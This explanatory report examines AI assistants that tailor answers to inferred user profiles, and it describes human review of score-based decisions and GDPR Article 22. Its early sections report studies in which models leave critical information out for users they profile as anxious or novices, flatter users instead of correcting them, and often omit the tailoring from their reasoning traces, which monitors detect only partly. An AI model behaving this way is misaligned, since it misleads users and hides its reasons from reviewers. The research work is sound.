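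Gema and colleagues also had two other models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-4o-mini, read transcripts and rate from 0 to 100 how far each answer was tailored to the user. They measured success as the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen tailored transcript above an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73, mostly from the conversation and the answer. Adding the trace raised its score by at most 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue was in a tool result. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.64 to 0.74 and gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the trace. Both monitors did worse where more of the tailoring went unrecorded. Monitors this accurate could help an auditor choose which transcripts to read first, but they are not accurate enough to settle a dispute about one decision.

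The test has several limits. The researchers wrote the tool calls in advance, so the models never chose what to look up, and each model gave only one response per conversation. Closed models from companies such as Anthropic and Google may behave differently. A second AI judge found the same main patterns but gave every model a higher VCR. The two judges' chance-corrected agreement on whether a trace stated a decision to tailor was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the exact rates. The VCR measures disclosure and cannot establish cause. A model may state an intention that had no effect on its answer, and a missing statement does not prove deliberate concealment.

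The rates also don't separate proper tailoring from improper. All 15 models followed the cue more readily for users who claimed expertise than for users who said they were novices, and Gema and colleagues point out that a careful assistant should hedge more with a novice. Proper tailoring still needs to be recorded, because the profile behind it may be wrong. If an assistant mistakes a patient for a nurse and leaves out the basics, the patient can't tell from the answer that anything is missing, and without a record a reviewer can't tell why the assistant left them out.

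### Comparing decisions with and without the profile

A more direct test is to change the profile, keep everything else the same and run the decision again. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this for hiring, university admissions and loans. For loans, they took 2,500 synthetic applications and used software to write two versions of each that differed in one trait. They compared the number of applicants the model approved only in the first version with the number it approved only in the second. If the trait has no influence, the two numbers should be about equal. They flagged a trait if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model cited the trait in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

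Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. In hiring, the researchers changed only names and pronouns to signal gender. Five of the seven models favoured women, usually without citing gender as a reason.

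The mention of a trait in a trace doesn't prove that the trait influenced the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast's traces often included applicants' demographics, and in loan decisions described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

This method finds an influence only if a person or a program tests for it. A rewritten application may also differ from the original in unintended ways, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate traits for such reasons. The result concerns thousands of applications, but for a single applicant, a changed decision may only mean that the case was borderline and the model reacted to a small change in wording, so a reviewer would need to run each version several times.

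Cahyono applied the same idea to assistants with memory, asking 100 everyday questions on subjects such as insurance and household safety and varying only the assistant's memory of the user. In an earlier, unrelated chat, for example about organising a garage, the user had remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. All five models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of them then left critical information out of later answers 5 to 14 percentage points more often, and most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

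The measured effect of the remark depends heavily on the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite omitted something critical in 16% of answers with no earlier chat, 27% after a chat without the remark, and 29% after the same chat with the remark. Most of the increase therefore came from having any earlier chat in memory. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear effect of the remark itself (8 points). A stated preference had a much larger effect on Gemini, which omitted something critical in 64% of answers when its memory contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

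Cahyono's traces also show that a recorded decision to tailor an answer to the user is fairly good evidence of tailoring, but that the lack of one is only weak evidence that none took place. When DeepSeek had a memory describing the user as anxious, 78% of its traces contained a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% without that memory. Before answering a question about buying a house near a river, it wrote "Avoid numbers, just types", and its answer omitted the fact that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days. DeepSeek's traces recorded a planned omission for 16 of its 18 answers that lacked critical information, but the traces of GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna recorded none for theirs.

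Comparing answers produced with and without the profile can also show what the personalised answer lacks. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested left out more of the useful options when it had the user's profile than when it did not.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta counted how often 14 models agreed with users when they should have corrected or challenged them. They compared answers given with no profile, with the user's own profile and with someone else's. Placing the user's own profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models responded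 to the profile's content, not merely its presence. *APeB* (2026) found a similar pattern in 500 shopping sessions. Models predicted purchases much better from a user's own history than from a stranger's, and a stranger's history was only slightly better than none.

Swapping in a stranger's profile is a weaker test than it looks, because another user's history differs in subject matter as well as in preferences (*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, 2026). Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated each question for a particular invented person, so a stranger's profile may have had no effect because it was off topic. A stricter comparison keeps the topic and reverses the preference, as in the Greene County example. In that example, the answer without any cue was uninformative because GPT-OSS-120B refused to help.

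### A record that a reviewer could test

To test an inference, a reviewer needs to know its source, the system's confidence in it and what the system decides without it. For the assistant that bought a 6 a.m. ticket to Lyon, the record would contain the inference that its user puts price before comfort, the past bookings behind it, a confidence of perhaps 80%, and the ticket the assistant chooses without the inference. The reviewer could check the bookings and find that the user had paid for those trips herself but not for this one. If the assistant chooses the same ticket without the inference, the inference did not cause the mistake.

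Cahyono also recommends that assistants store each belief about a user with its source, but a source alone is not enough. In a case from *TRACE* (2026), a user first preferred familiar places and predictable outings, but later described exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. The system had both observations on record when the user asked about a rigid six-hour guided tour, but its advice still relied on the old preference. Checking the source would have confirmed that the user once held that preference. A confidence score can help a reviewer decide what to check first, although low scores in Shaikh and colleagues' system were poor evidence that a proposition was false.

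ChatGPT now provides part of such a record. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced "memory sources", which show a user the saved memories or past chats behind a personalised answer. OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors and some of the chats that ChatGPT searched. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources do not appear when a user shares a conversation by link. This protects the user's privacy, but it also hides the sources from an outside reviewer who receives the link.

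The same page describes an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat, which ignores existing memories and custom instructions. A user can repeat her question there and compare the answers, though ChatGPT may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. A loan applicant cannot do this, because only the lender or the developer can run the model again, and the law does not always give her access to the result.

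The comparison is harder when the profile exists only inside the network, because deleting a stored memory does not stop the model from drawing the same conclusion again from the user's message. The tester then has to know which cue to change and change it, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with names and pronouns.

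## How well people review decisions based on scores

A reviewer with a complete record can still make a lender's decisions worse, because she will sometimes override a score that was right. Review improves accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose that every case has a right decision, that there are only two options, such as lend or refuse, and that the score points to the right one in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer overrides a share *r* of the wrong scores and a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy after review is then:

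*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first part counts the right scores she left alone, and the second counts the wrong scores she corrected. Without her, accuracy would be *a*, so review helps only if:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*

A score might be right for 800 of 1,000 applications. If the reviewer overrides 30% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones, she corrects 60 decisions but introduces 80 errors, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If she overrides half of the wrong scores and still 10% of the right ones, she corrects 100 decisions and introduces 80 errors, and accuracy rises to 82%.

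The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. At 80% accuracy, she has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong score as a right one. At 95%, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that fits this pattern. Across more than a hundred studies, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Performance fell where the AI alone had done better than the people alone, and rose where it had not.

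The condition treats every mistake as equally bad. A lender that cared more about wrongful refusals than about defaults might accept lower accuracy in return for fewer false positives. The condition also assumes that someone knows which scores were wrong, but a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused were scored wrongly.

### Laypeople and professionals in experiments

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) avoided this problem by using past defendants whom US courts had released before trial, so the outcomes were known. They asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Every participant saw 25 defendants, and about half also saw a risk model's estimate for each one.

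With a cut-off of 50%, people with the score had a false positive rate of 14.8%, lower than the 17.7% for people without it but higher than the 10.1% for the model alone. Participants also judged their own work poorly, since the more confident ones did slightly worse.

Participants went above the model's estimate in 30.0% of cases involving black defendants and 22.0% of those involving white defendants. Green and Chen traced the gap to details such as prior convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the model had already counted.

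Professionals were no better at telling good advice from bad in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the summer of 2023, each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen added up numbers, or how much money that applicant returned in a lending game.

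A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals still gave the generic AI's grades as much weight as the fair AI's.

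Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

But even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good. This reluctance is compatible with the effect on gender bias, because advice that people often ignore can still change enough close choices to reverse a bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who also study hiring, note that few evaluations compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together, as this one does.

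### Randomised trials with judges

Studies with paid volunteers and simulated loans can only suggest what a judge would do. Two experiments in US courts tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without a deposit.

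Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial assigned cases between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment, in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

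The judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably change how often the judge was wrong about who would commit a new crime. There was also no clear sign that the judge overrode the recommendation in the right cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe what defendants who got cash bail would have done without it. They could still estimate how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate, because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without one. They could only calculate a range for the error rate of a court that always followed the PSA, but that was enough to show that such a court would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, so the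 final analysis may differ.

In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from the paperwork without a hearing. In cases where the PSA favored release, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time if they did not see it and about 72% of the time if they did. The PSA therefore had a modest influence in both Utah and Wisconsin, although the Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the PSA.

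A judge can also depart from an accurate score without making a mistake. The PSA predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail but, as Imai and colleagues point out, not whether bail would change that. Some defendants will stay out of trouble either way, and others will offend either way. Bail prevents some of the rest from offending and may lead others to offend, for example if they lose a job while in jail. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant for whom bail would make no difference has overridden the score for a good reason. Researchers cannot tell how often this happens by counting overrides.

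### Overrides in everyday use

Judges in other states have acted much like those in Utah. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial decision. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its earlier level. The paper cites similar results from Virginia, where judges also relied less on the tool over time. Courts kept using risk scores despite these results, and Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the PSA.

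European agencies have reported far fewer overrides:

- **Poland.** From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.
- **Spain.** Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer another attack. Officers could raise the automatic rating, but they kept it in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation. The Interior Ministry introduced a revised version in 2025.
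- **Catalonia.** Prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Figures published in 2021 put the share of ratings that staff changed at about 3%. The tool was still in use when Eticas audited it in 2024.

A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. If 20% of VioGén's ratings had been wrong, officers who changed 5% of them could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. If only 5% had been wrong, they could have corrected all of them. Judging whether a low rate is worrying therefore requires evidence about the system's accuracy.

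The best field evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, its child welfare hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from administrative records. Staff then decide whether to investigate. In the tool's early years, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

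The staff also made the outcomes less unequal. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) covers four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with staff deciding, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the tool alone. The smaller gap shows that the staff did more than approve scores, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

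Strong evidence on how well people review score-based decisions is scarce. Eiermann et al. (2026), in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, observe that how staff combine their own expertise with a score has been hard to study.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* can lead a reviewer to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow the system despite evidence that it is wrong. Expertise does not prevent this. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The EDPS also suspects automation bias among police in Durham, England, who often followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. This is weaker evidence, because officers would also often follow a tool that was usually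 right.

*Anchoring* can affect even a reviewer who thinks for herself. She starts from the system's number and doesn't move far enough away from it. In Green and Chen's first experiment, 79 of the 156 people who described how they had used the score said they took it as their baseline. However, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) found no anchoring when it compared people who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the score with people who did not have to.

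Workload limits how closely people can review each decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. The study had no group with more time per answer, so it can't show how many more errors people would have caught with a lighter workload.

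Fear of blame can lead a reviewer to accept a score she doubts. She can blame the system if she follows a wrong score, but not if she overrides a right one. The EDPS lists this fear among the reasons reviewers do not use their formal authority. Loyalty can have the same effect. In follow-up interviews, participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

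In bail decisions, the same fear may encourage overrides. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may hear about it, but hardly anyone hears about a person who stayed in jail needlessly. That could explain why judges in Kentucky and Utah rejected so many recommendations to release, although neither state's figures test this explanation.

*Lack of independent information* may matter most. Green and Chen's participants saw only the five facts that the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had almost nothing to help them catch the model's errors, and when they reacted to a prior conviction they counted it twice, because the score already reflected it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could also use what the caller had said, which the tool did not consider. A loan officer who sees only the application form and a 12% risk of default has little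 basis for questioning the score. The traveller whose assistant booked the 6 a.m. flight to Lyon is in a good position to review that choice, because she knows that her employer is paying.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his argument from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). A policy may let an agency use an algorithm with known faults as long as a person checks the results. If people can't reliably find the faults, the check does little except reassure the public and let the agency avoid accountability when the algorithm causes harm. Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

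The argument depends on the claim that people are bad at finding the faults. The experiments with laypeople and European professionals support that claim, but the results from Allegheny County suggest it isn't true in general. So do the decisions of the Wisconsin judge, who imposed less unnecessary bail than the PSA would have. Much of the difference is probably due to reviewers knowing things the system doesn't.

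Even so, a reviewer who outperforms a score does not justify buying the score. The judge in Dane County did better than the PSA, which is a reason for the county to keep its judge. But the PSA did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy, which is close to Green's point. An agency that defends a weak algorithm by praising its reviewers should have to explain why they need the algorithm. Speed or consistency might be a good reason, but the agency should then measure it.

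Green wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This seems reasonable, since a reviewer with the authority and time that regulators look for can still override too many correct scores. Gaube and colleagues share part of the concern, warning that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They see this as a reason to design oversight better. They also treat error detection as a more modest goal than *synergy*, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

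### Remedies that researchers have tested

In their second study, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score. 1,156 participants judged bail cases and 732 judged loans, each making 40 predictions. The table gives average accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.75.

| Condition | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
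| Person with the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person predicts first, then sees the score and can revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Person with the score, who learns the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

*Deciding before seeing the score* worked best, but the gain was small. In the bail cases, about 32% of defendants had broken the terms of their release. Someone who knew only this rate and answered 30% every time would have scored 0.781, about the same as the best group of participants.

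When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants who simply saw it gave it far more weight for black defendants than for white ones (0.50 against 0.12, where 1 means relying on it completely). Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the improvement in accuracy came from practice, since participants' initial predictions were already better than those of people who never saw a score. Predicting first costs a lender more, because the loan officer has to assess every application herself.

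Explanations of which facts had raised or lowered the score did not make people significantly more accurate than the score alone. In the loan cases, people with explanations relied more on the better predictions, but in the bail cases they relied more on the worse ones. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also displayed a grade for each trait. Users of the generic AI could therefore see that it marked women down, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Such explanations list what went into a score but do not show whether an input is false or something important is missing.

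Feedback on outcomes made people less accurate. After the first case, many participants moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome they saw was a yes or no. In practice, a lender could not provide immediate feedback, because a loan can take years to default.

A court could also show the score only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived a rule from the Wisconsin data that would show the PSA only when it flagged a risk of violence and its other two scores were fairly high. Their study did not test this rule in court, and the rule came from the same interim data as their other results.

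A deployer could use *planted errors* to measure its reviewers' accuracy directly. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags. A lender could mix invented applications in with real ones, some with scores it knows are wrong and some with scores it knows are right, and count how often reviewers override each kind. This would give it estimates of *r* and *s* without waiting for loans to default. The test only covers faults the lender has thought of, and reviewers may behave differently if they recognise the invented cases. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted errors make reviewers of risk scores more accurate over time.

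*Redesigning the reviewer's job* has the least evidence about accuracy. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the AI. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest limiting overrides to matters that only a person can judge, and reviewing overrides for bias. A lender could try this by asking loan officers to record, for each override, any relevant fact the model lacked, then checking whether overrides with such a fact turn out better than those without one.

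## When the law treats a human as having made the decision

EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, but those restrictions do not apply if a human made the decision. A loan officer who confirms every refusal adds nothing to a lender's accuracy, but her presence can change which law applies. Lenders, employers and platforms therefore have a reason to show that a human made the decision, and regulators and courts have had to work out when that is true.

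### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. To find out whether its Article 22 protects the applicant whom a lender refused over a 12% risk of default, a lawyer would check these points in order:

1. *Decision.* Someone or something must have settled how to treat her. The refusal clearly qualifies, and under a ruling from 2023 the score behind it may qualify too.
2. *Solely automated processing.* No human can have had a meaningful part in the decision. Profiling counts as automated processing, so a refusal that rests on an inferred profile alone meets this condition.
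3. *Legal or similarly significant effects.* A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that affect people to a similar degree: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.
4. *Exceptions.* The lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents.
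5. *Safeguards.* A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, and the lender then needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Inferences can also count as sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the name of someone's partner is sensitive if a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

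The condition about effects excludes many decisions by assistants. A non-refundable 6 a.m. ticket to Lyon is an annoyance, much less serious than losing a benefit. The case of the teacher whom a chatbot company mistakes for a minor is closer, and the answer depends on how much she needs the functions she loses.

If a human did make the decision, the applicant loses the protection of the GDPR's general ban on automating it and the right to have a human intervene. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the lender needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, and she can ask for a copy of it.

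### More than a token gesture

Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in February 2018 explain what "solely" means in Article 22. A company can't avoid the article by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to organise such reviews, also takes "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention.

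Formal authority to override a decision is not enough if managers discourage staff from using it. At the Polish job centres where staff rarely changed a profile, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. Staff also need time to use their authority, although the guidelines don't list this. Australian officials were formally responsible for checking the debt notices that an automated system called Robodebt sent to welfare recipients. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

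The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applied the test to hiring. Most employers it dealt with said their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The tools analyse written applications and skills tests, then give each candidate a "fit" score based on weights the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. Managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring ones.

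In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the answers of the green candidates and some of the amber ones, but only glances at those of the red candidates before rejecting them. The red candidates' rejections are solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

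The test therefore applies to each candidate separately. If 600 people apply and the tool marks 400 of them red, the manager may have made a real decision about only the other 200. The 400 she didn't consider have the strongest reason to complain. A survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, suggests that many employers reject candidates without anyone even glancing at their applications. The ICO cites the survey's finding that 37% automated rejections entirely.

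Human involvement also has to come at the right time. In the ICO's view, choosing the weights for a fit score doesn't count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. By the same reasoning, a credit committee that sets the limit at 10% has not decided about the applicant at 12%. A successful appeal may get her the loan, but it doesn't make the original refusal a human decision, because the reviewer must have real influence before the decision takes effect. Someone on the loop, who can stop a refusal before the letter goes out, could meet the test if they considered the applicant's case, but probably doesn't if they had a week to look at it and didn't.

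Other European regulators will look at hiring too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

### SCHUFA and the signature that comes later

In many decisions, one company produces the score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the result to banks and other firms. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

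The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 could apply to the score itself. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that it could. Producing the score is an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

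The Court considered each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knows, but would have no duty to tell her under the rules on automated decisions. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

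Suppose the lender in the running example buys its 12% estimate from an agency, and a loan officer signs the refusal. If she signs whatever decision the score implies, her signature does not make the decision a human one, and both the agency and the lender may have made solely automated decisions. If she instead reads the file and treats the score as one fact among several, the score is only advice.

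The difficult case is a conscientious officer who reads every file and could overrule the score, but nearly always follows it because it is usually better than her own judgement. Under the 2018 guidelines, she has made the lender's decision. Under SCHUFA, the agency may also have made a decision, because the lender draws strongly on its score. The officer's involvement therefore no longer protects the agency, which needs its own exception. The agency usually has no contract with the applicant, so it has to rely on the applicant's explicit consent or on a national law. The judges in Wiesbaden had doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring was good enough, and the Court left them to assess it.

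The Court gave no figure for "strongly". How often the officer agrees with the score is a poor measure of reliance, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate score. A lender could measure reliance better by withholding the score from a random share of its files and comparing decisions made with and without it, as the trial in Dane County did with its judge. An agency can't run this test alone, because its customers have the records of the decisions.

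The ruling's effect on lenders that calculate their own scores is less clear. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would also fit an internal score. But the gap in protection hardly arises when one company holds both the score and the reasons for it, so a court could limit SCHUFA to scores that one firm passes to another.

### The fine against Uber

Regulators imposed few large penalties under Article 22 until August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. The AP found that the ride-hailing company had let software suspend drivers and remove them from its platform. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, called the fine the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The largest is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending users'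 data to the United States.

In 2020, a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought a collective complaint against Uber to the French regulator, the CNIL, and added to it in 2021. The group represented 171 drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch regulator, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the two authorities worked on it together.

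The complaint had already led to two other fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

The latest decision covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended accounts when they detected signs of fraud, such as a driver taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. A suspended driver earned nothing through Uber until the suspension ended. The AP found that these were solely automated decisions because of what the CNIL describes as the "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

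Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. The company told Sterling that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that it never permanently removed those drivers without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent removals for low ratings. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it no longer removes drivers permanently by automated means alone, which would leave open whether it once did.

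Some of these arguments fit Article 22 better than others. If Uber can prove that a human reviewed the permanent removals, part of the case against it weakens. But a driver can dispute a suspension only after losing earnings, so the chance to do so is a safeguard, not human involvement in the decision. The length of a suspension is relevant to whether its effects were significant, though the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, emphasised that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

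Uber also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure covers one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the practice affected. The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, not on the number of drivers.

According to the EDPB, Uber has ended the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped the French drivers get their data, told Sterling it was preparing a class action for compensation.

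The AP found no human involvement, so its case does not depend on how much is enough. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to addressing that question in an earlier case against Uber, which had removed drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved, but the court regarded their part as little more than symbolic.

### Other rules, other lines

The UK, the EU's AI Act and California all deal with human involvement, but they attach different consequences to it.

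| Rule | When it applies | What follows | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Ban with three exceptions, plus safeguards | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Permission with safeguards; a ban with exceptions for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | High-risk AI system, whether or not a human decides | A design that people can oversee, override and stop | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
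| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in a significant decision | Notice, a right to opt out (with exceptions) and access to information | 1 January 2027 |

**United Kingdom.** The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Before the Act, UK law generally prohibited solely automated decisions unless one of three exceptions applied, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Article 22A now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When a company judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. This should make it harder to describe a fit score as mere support.

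For decisions that use sensitive data, Article 22B keeps a ban with exceptions. Article 22C contains the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

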